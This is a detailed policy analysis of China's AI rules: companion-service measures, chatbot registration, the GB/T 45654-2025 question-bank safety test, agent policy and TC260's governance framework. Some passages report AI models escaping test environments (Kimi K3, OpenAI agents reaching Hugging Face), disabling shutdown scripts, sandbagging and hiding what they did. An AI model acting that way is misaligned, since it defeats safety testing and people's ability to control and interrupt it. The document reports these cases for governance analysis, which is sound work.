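| Minors (12 → 14) | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's explicit consent | No virtual relatives, partners or other intimate relationships; other services need parental consent for under-14s |
| Elderly users (13 → 15) | No imitation of a user's relatives or close contacts | Drops the ban; requires guidance, warnings and help |
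| Training on user data (15 → 16) | Separate consent for any interaction data | Separate consent only for interaction data that is sensitive personal information |
| Serious risks (23 → 24) | Restrict or cut off the user concerned and report to the authorities | Restrict or suspend the risky service and keep records; no duty to report in this article |
| Penalties (29 → 30) | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension | Adds fines of 10,000–100,000 yuan, or 100,000–200,000 where the service has harmed life or health |

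Some rules stayed the same. A provider must still carry out a safety assessment when it launches a service, or when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It must also let users leave a conversation easily.

Concordia AI (2026) concludes in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* that the final version removed requirements that would have been hard for companies to implement at scale. The clearest example is human takeover, for which a service with millions of users would have needed trained staff at all hours to step into any conversation as soon as someone mentioned suicide. The draft also had providers assess every user's emotions and dependence on the service, whereas Article 13 of the final version has them identify safety risks more generally. This concession is limited, because Article 18 still requires providers to warn users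 who show signs of dependence, which they can't do without looking for those signs.

Other changes are harder to explain by practicality alone. It isn't obvious that companies would struggle to stop offering elderly users imitations of their relatives. The rule on user data matters more to AI developers. They can now train models on companion chats without the separate consent that the draft would have required, unless the chats contain sensitive personal information. Intimate conversations often will, so the benefit to developers depends on how broadly regulators define that category.

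The change to the article on serious risks has more practical effect than the deletion of "loss of control" from the draft's Article 3. Under the draft, a provider would have had to tell the authorities about a user who posed a serious danger. The final article covers dangerous services instead, and the provider only has to act and keep records. The deletion of "loss of control" is probably not the most important one for a safety analyst, because the phrase stood in a general sentence about supervision and no other article built on it. The risks that the draft did specify were dependence, manipulation and self-harm.

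### Article 14 and the shutdowns of July

Article 14 is the strictest part of the final text. It bans virtual relatives, virtual partners and other "virtual intimate relationships" for anyone under 18, even with a parent's permission. Providers must also identify minors while protecting users' privacy, switch them to a minors' mode and offer a way to appeal. Concordia AI describes several such modes for different ages, but the article could also mean one mode with settings for each age group.

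The final text strengthens some protections for minors and weakens others. The draft would have required a 16-year-old to get a guardian's consent for any emotional companionship service. The final text bars a 16-year-old from having a virtual girlfriend but allows them to use other human-like services without a guardian's consent.

The ban depends on companies identifying minors, which they had done badly. A state-media commentary on Huanqiu, *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*, cites press investigations which found that minors' modes were often a formality and that teenagers could easily get round them because the apps didn't require identity checks.

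On the day the measures took effect, China's two largest AI platforms closed their services for creating customised AI personas, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Millions of users had formed relationships with these characters, and they got ten days' notice. The fines alone would hardly worry companies of that size, but an order to suspend a service might. A platform that can't reliably tell adults from teenagers may find it safer to close a feature than to defend it. This explanation is an inference from the rule's text, and the companies may also have had commercial reasons.

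### What the changes reveal about influence

Neither the CAC's call for comments nor the final text names anyone who responded, so the best available evidence of influence is a match between what someone publicly asked for and what changed.

One such match concerns scope. Jia and Long wrote in January that the meaning of "emotional interaction" might need further clarification, and the final Article 2 narrows the term and lists exceptions. But any company with a customer-service chatbot had reason to make the same point, so the match doesn't show that the lawyers' comment caused the change. Dong and Wang still criticise the definitions in the final text, and want regulators to consider users' mental condition as well as their age when deciding who is vulnerable.

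Most of the softer provisions suit companies, but they also suit the ministries that joined at the end. The NDRC and MIIT both promote the use of AI, and could have asked for a narrower scope and a longer list of encouraged uses without being lobbied. The 2023 generative AI measures also became milder between draft and final, and the Future of Privacy Forum noted that more agencies had joined and the CAC had become less prominent. The lack of a duty to report is slightly better evidence of pressure from companies, since regulators rarely give up information willingly, but it is still uncertain because other laws may require some of the same reports.

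Public concern is a more likely source of the stricter provisions. Companies had little reason to ask for Article 14 or fines, and a ban on virtual partners for children is popular and easy to defend. Party ideology is also visible in the final Article 8, which has a longer list of forbidden political content than the draft, including "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own.

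Duan and colleagues (2026), also at Han Kun, report that within a few weeks of the final measures the CAC published a draft on "digital virtual humans", which covers AI systems that present themselves through a human-like figure. This is the pattern Sheehan describes, in which regulators issue a rule for one application and then fill the gaps with another rule.

### The national AI law

A comprehensive AI law would go through the national legislature instead. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would start preparing a draft that year to submit to the legislature. Sheehan expected a first version in late 2023 or 2024. His precedent was the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, for which the government drew on narrow internet rules that had accumulated for years.

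The plan for a unified AI law had lost momentum by mid-2024, when a legislative official signalled a preference for smaller pieces of legislation. In April 2026, nearly three years after the plan was announced, people were still debating whether to have such a law at all. According to Concordia AI, two articles in state media that month argued that the conditions for a unified law were "not ripe" and that a systematic AI law was "not advisable", because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. In the meantime, regulators have used narrower rules and standards.

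Legal scholars have filled the gap with drafts of their own.

| Draft | Written by | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Model Law 1.0 (August 2023) | A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) | Central oversight combined with self-assessment by industry |
| Scholars' proposal (2024) | Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) | Sandbox testing and tax incentives for research; stricter export controls on critical AI technologies |
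| AI Basic Law 1.0 (April 2026) | Scholars at Nanjing University Law School, led by Chen Kun | General principles, with details left to later regulations |

The descriptions of the first two drafts come from *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), which compares AI governance in several jurisdictions. Concordia AI compares all three drafts and notes that the Nanjing draft is 13 pages long, while the others are about 30 pages each. Chen has argued for a short basic law and three separate statutes, one each on risk, innovation and the public sector.

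The Nanjing draft would apply to frontier models mainly through its risk tiers. It prohibits uses such as terrorism, large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors. Its high-risk tier includes systems that could trigger systemic risk through, among other things, their capacity for "social mobilization" or "cross-border diffusion". A model that helped people attack power grids would probably fall into this tier, because the draft also names critical infrastructure and threats to life. These categories describe uses and effects on society. Concordia AI's summary mentions no threshold of computing power or dangerous capability, the usual way for a rule to identify frontier developers.

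The words "expert suggestion draft" (专家建议稿) in a title mean that the text is a proposal by scholars, not a government bill. Foreign readers can easily confuse the two, since these proposals have numbered articles and official-sounding names. The CASS group, for example, is part of a state academy and wrote its draft within a "Major National Condition Research Project", but DigiChina's English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), calls it an "unofficial scholars' draft". A government bill would come from the State Council under its legislative plan and go to the National People's Congress. Scholars can publish a draft whenever they like, and neither the State Council nor the legislature has to respond.

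An expert draft shows which ideas are respectable among Chinese lawyers, and officials may borrow a clause from it later, but it doesn't show what the government intends to require of developers.

### Who drives policy

Analysts disagree about how much these outsiders matter. Xuechen Chen of Northeastern University London and Lu Xu of Lancaster University argue that companies and social actors shape China's AI safeguards together with regulators, according to Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven*. A report by LeidenAsiaCentre (2025) also finds that many actors take part and calls the policymaking "highly contested". By contrast, an article in Lawfare argues that the process is centralised and shaped mostly by state mandates and regulators. The newsletter Geopolitechs makes the narrower objection that much of the academic debate foreigners follow barely reaches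 policymakers.

The human-like measures support part of Chen and Xu's argument. The text changed substantially in less than four months, mostly in ways companies would have wanted, and public worry about children plausibly explains the strictest article. But companies could not prevent that article, and two of the largest gave up a popular product when it took effect, so companies are at most junior partners in making policy. The Lawfare article is right that the state made the final decision, but the state here means five agencies with different aims, which leaves more room for argument than the word "centralised" suggests.

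Geopolitechs's objection is harder to test on this rule, because Dong and Wang's academic criticism came after the final text and could not have affected it. The AI law is a better test, and the newsletter's scepticism looks justified there so far, because scholars have written three complete drafts in three years and there is still no bill. The main counterexample is the case of the delivery workers, where sociologists' research did end up in a binding rule, but only after a journalist had turned it into a story that angered millions of people.

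## What the binding rules require and how models are tested

A company that trains its own language model and offers it to the Chinese public as a chatbot is mainly subject to the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. Older rules on algorithms require a separate filing, and newer rules require labels on AI-generated content. Nearly all of these duties apply to the chatbot as a public service. Regulators examine the model because the service runs on it, which explains most of the gaps described below.

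### From a finished model to a registered service

The measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The duties to assess and register apply only to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which roughly means services that could influence what many people think or help them act together. These duties almost certainly apply to a chatbot that millions of people can ask about politics, but might not apply to a tool that removes the background from photos.

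The next step is the algorithm filing. Xie, Ren and Zhou, lawyers at Han Kun, explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) that the deep synthesis rules cover text generation and require both the company running a service and its "technical supporters" to file. The company gives the CAC's algorithm registry a security self-assessment and information on how it trained and deployed the algorithm, including the datasets. The registry then publishes a shortened version of the filing, as Sheehan describes.

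Registering the service itself is a separate and more demanding procedure. The company applies through the CAC's local office and submits the security assessment explained in the next part. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that registration there took two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

A company that builds its chatbot on somebody else's registered model needs only an entry on a local list (登记) if it calls that model directly, through a programming interface or in some other way. The table shows how both lists have grown. The figures for 2026 come from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*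 (2026), with the 2024 row calculated by subtraction.

| Date | Services registered nationally | Applications on local lists |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The local lists are now growing faster than the national register. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that the totals count neither models nor companies. One developer can register several services, and hundreds of applications can call the same model. Analysts sometimes mistakenly quote the larger total as the number of Chinese models.

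### The test in the national standard

Companies first followed TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, for the security assessment in Article 17 of the measures. SESEC describes the document as setting a clear standard. A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it and took effect on 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated both, the first as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and the second as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

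According to its introduction, the newer standard supports registration, but CSET doubts that the stricter parts can be enforced while Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

Both documents list the same 31 risks, in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography |
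| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, invading privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine or finance |

The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions to cover all 31 risks. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can distribute the rest as it likes. It also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer.

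The second of those smaller banks tests whether a model refuses too much. It must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and a model that refuses too many of them fails. A developer worried about censorship therefore can't pass by training its model to refuse anything political, even though such a model would do very well on the questions it is supposed to refuse.

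Assessors then draw random samples. They also check the training data. The company may not use a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy" (a Chinese legal category for undesirable but lawful material).

| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, with software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |
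| Answers to the main bank, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean |
| Answers to the main bank, with software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

An answer is "clean" if it contains none of the 31 risks. The 90 percent threshold applies to the model's raw output, so a company can't reach it by adding a filter that hides bad answers from users.

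These numbers are nearly identical in the two documents, but their status differs. TC260-003 put them all in its main text. The main text of GB/T 45654-2025 contains the 90 percent threshold and a general rule that the model must refuse extreme questions and answer all others. The refusal rates and sample sizes appear only in an annex marked "for reference".

### A model that passes

Suppose the start-up's main bank has exactly 2,000 questions, 60 of them about the promotion of terrorism or extremism. Assessors draw 1,000 questions, read the answers and find 930 clean (93 percent). Software checks another sample of 1,000 and finds 945 clean (94.5 percent). The model refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96 percent) and 12 of the 300 it should answer (4 percent). If the training data also passes its checks, the model has met every numerical threshold.

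There is no separate threshold for each risk, however, so the model could pass despite failing every sampled question on terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 30 of the 60 terrorism questions, and all 30 could be among the model's 70 bad answers in the sample that people read. The same could happen in the refusal test. A bank of 500 needs only 20 questions on terrorism, about 12 of which would appear in a sample of 300, and the model wrongly answered exactly 12 questions. An official who read the answers would presumably object, even though the percentages meet the thresholds.

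The company also has a lot of influence over its own result because it writes the test questions. The newer standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, but it has no clause that keeps those questions separate from the ones in the final test, so a company could train its model on the questions used to test it.

Under TC260-003, the company could carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside body. If it assessed itself, at least three people had to sign the report, including its legal representative and the people in charge of safety and of legal compliance. A company that failed a requirement could explain what it had done instead or how it planned to comply. The report could then conclude that the company "partially" met the requirements, which left the decision to the regulator.

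### What the result leaves out

A pass is decent evidence that a model seldom produces content that is illegal or embarrassing in China when asked for it directly. Analysts can learn almost nothing about frontier risk from it, because none of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Assessors also only read the model's answers and never give it a task to carry out.

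Questions about weapons could still appear under headings such as terrorism or endangering national security, but they would test only whether the model refuses, not how much it could help an attacker who got past the refusal. A model with no useful knowledge of pathogens could get the same score as one with a great deal.

The test is even less relevant to deception and loss of control. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. A bank of 2,000 questions about prohibited content would not have revealed that ability.

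The omission is more striking because the older document, TC260-003, did mention these risks. It told companies to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to models that could help someone write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for these risks. When TC260 began turning the document into a national standard in 2024, Ng noted that the first draft had dropped these long-term risks and that it was unclear whether the final text would restore them. The final standard did not restore them, though it did add other things, including checks for hidden backdoors and rules for models that run on phones.

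Ng also argued that regulators could use the existing system to address frontier risks if they became worried enough, for example by asking developers to test whether their models help with biological weapons as part of their self-assessments. They still could, and this is probably the CAC's quickest option because it would not require a new law or agency. The CAC would need trusted tests, and perhaps a way to stop companies from writing their own test questions.

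### Labels and duties after launch

Once the chatbot is online, the company must show users the registered model's name and registration number, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

It also has to label what the chatbot produces. The deep synthesis rules already required a conspicuous label on content that might confuse or mislead the public. The labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, go further and require two kinds of label. Users can see or hear the explicit label, which might be a line of text or a spoken notice. The implicit label is in the file's metadata and records that the content is AI-generated and which service made it. The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 specifies the formats. These rules bind the services that generate content and the platforms that distribute it. The CAC, MIIT, the police and the broadcasting regulator share enforcement.

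If the company discovers that its chatbot has produced illegal content, the generative AI measures require it to stop the output, remove the material, correct the model and report to the authorities. The standard adds more routine duties:

- employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service
- let users turn off the use of their conversations for training, in no more than four clicks if the option is in a menu
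- repeat the safety assessment after an important update to the model
- suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content

The duty to reassess after an update is the most useful of these for frontier safety, because a model can gain capabilities between versions, but the company would be repeating the same test. The duty to report also concerns illegal content, so these measures do not clearly require a developer to tell anyone if it finds that its model is unexpectedly good at breaking into computers.

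### Enforcement

The CAC's strongest power is over whether a service can launch. Reuters reports that Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the agency finished the generative AI measures, and that they released several major products once the rules took effect. Registration (备案) is formally a filing, but for a developer waiting for its registration number, it may work much like a licence.

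After products launch, regulators enforce the rules mostly through campaigns. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products and removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The national register and the local lists together had 1,843 entries at the end of August, so most of the 14,000 products were probably small, unregistered applications rather than well-known models.

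These totals show that the CAC is active, but not how often it punishes developers for skipping registration or doing a careless assessment. Public information on such individual cases is much harder to find. Under the measures, most penalties come from older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

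### What has widened the scope since 2023

The human-like interaction measures added duties for one type of product, and the CAC registered one such service in September and October 2026. Three other changes are broader, but they require very different things of developers.

| Change | Does it bind developers? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law | It is law, but the article sets tasks for the state | The CAC coordinates; MIIT and the police act in their own fields |
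| Science ethics review rules | Yes, for institutions doing the research they cover | The ministry responsible for the field; MIIT leads on AI |
| Agent policy of May 2026 | Probably only indirectly | No separate mechanism; the CAC can use registration |

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and mentions AI for the first time. The new article supports research, training data and computing power, and calls for better ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It describes what the state should do, so a developer can't easily break it. Its value is that the CAC or another agency could later base specific duties on it. The same amendment raised the maximum fine for the most serious violations of the law's other provisions to 10 million yuan, which could matter more to a company in the short run.

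Ethics review starts while research is still being planned, well before registration. The general rules on reviewing science and technology, in force since December 2023, require institutions working in ethically sensitive areas of AI to have a review committee, which in most cases does the first review. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts, including those involving models capable of mobilising the public and highly autonomous decision systems used where there are risks to safety or health. The second category is closer to loss of control than anything in the chatbot test, but it is defined by where the system will be used, so a very capable general-purpose model with no declared use in a risky setting might not qualify.

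The May 2026 agent policy from the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT addresses "operational loss of control". According to Reuters in The Standard, developers should also guard against poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities, tell users about decisions an agent makes by itself, and leave the final decision to the user. The agencies issued the policy as joint opinions, which affect companies only indirectly, although Reuters calls these "rules" that "require" improvements. Until the planned mandatory standard on agent safety is finished, a developer that ignored the policy would be more likely to displease the regulator than to be fined.

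The CAC already has some power over agents through the register. In September 2026 it announced the registration of three services that run on phones, including Honor's "YOYO Claw" and Xiaomi's "miclaw", according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026). The names suggest that both are agents in the style of OpenClaw. OpenClaw's rapid spread in China led several agencies to issue security warnings earlier in the year, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. For services on phones, GB/T 45654-2025 requires keyword checks, safety logs and security updates, which would help investigators after something had gone wrong. But the test still consists of questions and answers, so it wouldn't show whether an agent stops when its user tells it to.

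### A model used only inside a company

If the Hangzhou start-up never opens its chatbot to the public and uses the model only to help its own engineers write code, it doesn't have to register. Article 2 of the generative AI measures excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. GB/T 45654-2025 likewise defines a generative AI service as one provided "to the public".

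A bank is outside the measures if its staff use a model to summarise documents, but inside them if it puts the same model into its customer app. The boundary is less clear if employees use the model to draft replies to customers and check each one before sending it. The bank then has a good argument that it isn't offering a generative AI service, but the definition doesn't settle the point. Selling other companies access through a programming interface carries a greater risk of falling under the measures, since the standard lists such interfaces among the ways of providing a service.

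Other rules still apply to internal models, including those on data protection and, for projects in sensitive categories, ethics review. None requires testing for dangerous capabilities. This may be the largest gap for a safety analyst, because a laboratory normally has its most capable model in-house for some time before releasing it, and accidents can happen in that period. The OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an evaluation, not from a public product. A Chinese laboratory could run a similar evaluation without registering anything.

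### Open weights without a public service

The start-up could also upload its model's weights for anyone to download and offer no chatbot or programming interface of its own. On a plain reading, it still doesn't have to register, because publishing weights doesn't provide generated content to the public. GB/T 45654-2025 also describes a provider as someone who offers a service through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." The CAC could argue that the "etc." covers downloadable weights, but as the rules stand, whoever turns the weights into a public service must register.

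It is less clear whether the algorithm filing duty applies. The deep synthesis rules extend it to technical supporters, which could include a developer whose weights run inside other companies' chatbots. That would be strange if the developer had no contract with those companies and might not know they existed. The answer would probably depend on whether the developer had helped them.

Developers still have a practical reason to register their models. A company that directly uses a registered model can take the local route, while one that builds on an unregistered model would have to complete the national procedure itself. TC260-003 strengthened this incentive by requiring providers that used someone else's foundation model to choose a registered one, but GB/T 45654-2025 no longer contains that clause. Most of the best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models also run their own chatbots,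 which they have to register in any case.

However, someone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing, and the 95 percent refusal rate then no longer applies to their version. They also have no duty to register that version if they run it privately. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, conclude in a paper summarised by *AI Safety in China* that the country lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models or track their spread. They don't think such models urgently need regulation yet, but they warn that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this. They propose a permanent centre to assess the risks.

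## National standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework

The standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets the safety test for public chatbots, and standards will probably also set the next detailed requirements, for AI agents. Standards committees therefore decide much of what China's AI rules mean in practice. TC260, the most important of these committees for safety, also writes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which sets out the dangers its drafters see in AI and the measures they propose.

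### From proposal to published standard

A ministry, research institute or company can propose a national standard, and the Standardization Administration of China decides which proposals become official projects. In mid-2026 the agency's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) approved work on 29 mandatory standards, including one on AI agents. The agency told ministries and technical committees to organise drafting, public comment and technical review, and to keep strictly to the schedule.

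A group of institutes and companies, often including firms the standard will apply to, then writes the text. ByteDance's cloud business, Xiaomi, Kuaishou and Lenovo helped write a recent series of standards on how agents connect to one another, according to etnet. Such firms know the technology well, but they have a reason to keep the requirements cheap to meet.

The working group's members vote on a draft before it goes out for public comment. On 18 July 2026 TC260's AI group voted on six documents about using AI safely in broadcasting, education, finance, health care, emergency management and government, according to a Sina blog post, *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026). After the comment period the drafters revise the text, experts review it, and the national authorities approve and number it.

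The prefix of that number shows whether the document is mandatory (GB), recommended (GB/T) or guidance (GB/Z). The six sector documents will become GB/Z documents. Journalists tend to call all three types "national standards". UDN's *大陸發布首套智能體互聯國家標準 擬建立Agent「數位身分證」* (2026) uses that phrase for the seven-part series on connecting agents, published on 26 June 2026. The series is numbered GB/Z 185-2026, so no company has to follow it.

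The CAC relies on TC260's test when it registers chatbots, which has made a voluntary text compulsory in practice, and it may soon do the same with agents. In *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026), the legal scholar Zhao Jingwu reports that the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission has issued a national plan for 2026–30 that calls for better assessment and filing of agents, on-device large models and human-like services. If the CAC starts to register agents, it will need criteria for assessing them, and TC260's standards are the obvious choice.

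The authorities can also make a voluntary standard mandatory. Two parts of the series on connecting agents describe an identity code for each agent, a sort of digital identity card. The market regulator plans to make these parts mandatory at a suitable time, etnet reports. Developers can therefore learn quite a lot from voluntary guidance about what the law may require in two years.

### TC260 and its working group on AI

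TC260 used to handle AI safety in a group for emerging technologies that also dealt with quantum computing. On 20 March 2026 it announced a separate working group, WG9, which first met on 31 March. AI Safety in China lists the group's leaders, and the right-hand column of the table adds which part of the state each leader's employer is connected to.

| Post | Name | Employer | Connected with |
|---|---|---|---|
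| Chair | Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research laboratory |
| Vice-chair | Zhang Zhen | CNCERT | CAC |
| Vice-chair | Wei Kai | CAICT | MIIT |
| Vice-chair | Sheng Xiaobao | Third Research Institute | Ministry of Public Security |
| Vice-chair | Hou Yuanwei | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center | Ministry of State Security, according to most Western analysts |

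This lets four agencies that might otherwise argue over a finished rule argue about it while engineers are still drafting it. None of the five obviously represents the NDRC.

At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for ways in which countries could recognise each other's test results. Four days later TC260 published its priorities for 2026:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
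- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- human-like interaction services
- agent safety
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

The list is more ordinary than Zhou's speech. None of the six is a test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a pathogen, though work on guardrails or agents could relate to severe harm.

WG9's work also includes updating the AI Safety Standards System, a January 2025 plan in which TC260 listed the standards it meant to write for the first framework. Technical standards plans already included frontier risks at that time, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Two further editions of the framework have come out since, and a revised list would be the best public guide to what WG9 will work on next. Concordia AI joined WG9 in spring 2026, which makes it well placed to report on this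 work but not a detached observer of the group.

### Standards bodies on the industry ministry's side

MIIT has its own standards committees, including one for AI, and its own class of industry standards. Their main purpose is to develop the industry. *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024), the government's guide to standards for the AI industry, sets the goal of seizing an early lead in developing that industry. It divides the industry into four layers (computing power, algorithms and data; development frameworks; models; applications) and presents standards as a way to spread technology and help companies grow. Industrial security comes last in its list of purposes.

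The division of labour used to be fairly clear, with TC260 handling safety and MIIT handling industrial uses, but agents have blurred it. MIIT's seventh batch of planned industry standards for 2026 includes projects on AI safety governance, agent interfaces and secure use of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools and data (DoNews, *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议*, 2026). The series on connecting agents also came largely from MIIT's side. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), under the ministry, coordinated more than 70 organisations to write it (iXBT, *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа*, 2026).

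Some institutes work on standards for both the CAC and MIIT. CESI is now a lead drafter of the mandatory agent standard, for which the CAC is responsible, and WG9's vice-chair, Wei Kai, comes from an MIIT think tank. For a developer, the main difference is who will use the standard. The CAC is likely to consult a TC260 standard when deciding whether a product may launch, whereas an MIIT industry standard is more likely to matter for product certification or winning a contract.

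### Three editions of the framework

The table compares the framework's three editions. Its sources are China Daily's interview with the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, SESEC, and the text of the third edition.

| Edition | Released | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | A list of risks inherent in AI and risks from its use, with countermeasures |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Derivative risks, such as effects on jobs and ethics; principles for trustworthy AI; grading of risks; advice for each stage of a system's life |
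| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Separate categories for agents and for robots and other "embodied" AI; an appendix on managing agents; boxes on reported incidents |

The framework's first edition already gave frontier risk "substantial treatment", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, so the table does not show that Chinese experts discovered this risk in 2026. Sheehan and Singer found growing concern in the second edition about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, though they thought its countermeasures for open models were weak.

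In the third edition, TC260 writes that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open-weight model's safeguards, and that the developer can't repair every copy afterwards. It also criticises closed models, because the company alone designs their safeguards and outsiders find them hard to audit. The committee doesn't say which type it considers safer, which suits China because its best-known models are open.

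All three editions have an official English version, and the third prints the Chinese and English texts in one document. SESEC describes the first as a neutral, adaptable toolbox that other countries could use. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates the CAC's statement on the second, in which the agency hoped for cross-border governance. The drafters knew that foreigners would read these texts, so they may have included passages on loss of control partly for that audience. But they had little reason to fill pages with technical countermeasures just to impress it.

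### What the third edition contains

Xinhua names two of the bodies that helped TC260 write the third edition: the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre, both part of the regulator's (CAC's) system. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, says 26 organisations helped in total.

The text opens with five principles:

1. Be inclusive but prudent. Regulators should tolerate some mistakes, for example in "sandboxes" where companies try out new products under supervision, but should act promptly on risks to the public, national security or the survival of humanity.
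2. Match measures to risk, and adjust them quickly.
3. Combine technical and management measures, and give developers, service providers and users separate responsibilities.
4. Cooperate internationally, including through the new World AI Cooperation Organization.
5. Make applications trustworthy and prevent loss of control, so that AI always stays under human control.

The introduction to these principles makes innovation the first priority and, in the same sentence, calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic AI risks. The document doesn't explain what should happen when the two conflict.

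They then sort risks into three classes.

| Class | Source of the danger | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment | False outputs, biased algorithms, poisoned data, models that deceive their testers |
| Application | Mistaken, excessive or malicious use | Agents that exceed their permissions, robots that injure people, automated cyber attacks |
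| Derivative | Effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics | Changes to the structure of society, AI that escapes human control |

Loss-of-control risks appear in all three classes. Models that take system permissions without authorisation count as an inherent risk. The application class includes agents that form an intention to attack other systems while pursuing a legitimate goal. Escape from human control itself is in the derivative class, alongside effects on culture and the environment. The classes group risks by source, so a risk's class doesn't indicate its severity.

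The passage closest to Western research on frontier risk is a box about unexpected autonomous behaviour. Besides the models that disabled shutdown scripts, TC260 cites models that recognised a test and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done to get a better result. Western researchers call such underperformance "sandbagging". TC260 also mentions models that broke out of their test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores, which closely resembles the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens both the validity of safety tests and people's ability to control and interrupt these systems.

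TC260 wrote both this last warning and the question-bank test in China's own rules. If a model can recognise a test and behave differently, a good score on that test is weaker evidence than it seems.

The box attributes its examples to "industry reports" and names no model or company. It shows that the drafters follow the international research on these problems and take it seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone has seen the same behaviour in a Chinese model.

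TC260 goes further in the preface than in the box, writing that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating pattern in which models recursively improve themselves, and that its speed and direction might go beyond what humans can foresee and control. This is a remarkable statement for a committee under the CAC's guidance. But the preface asks only for attention and vigilance, which a company could neither comply with nor violate.

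The first of the three appendices covers grading, which under the second principle depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. OhmyNews reports a scale of five levels, with detailed rules for each industry to follow. Including intelligence could matter for frontier safety, since registration and ethics review depend mostly on a system's use. But a very capable model that a laboratory hasn't released might still get a low grade for how widely it is used, and it isn't clear how the three measures combine.

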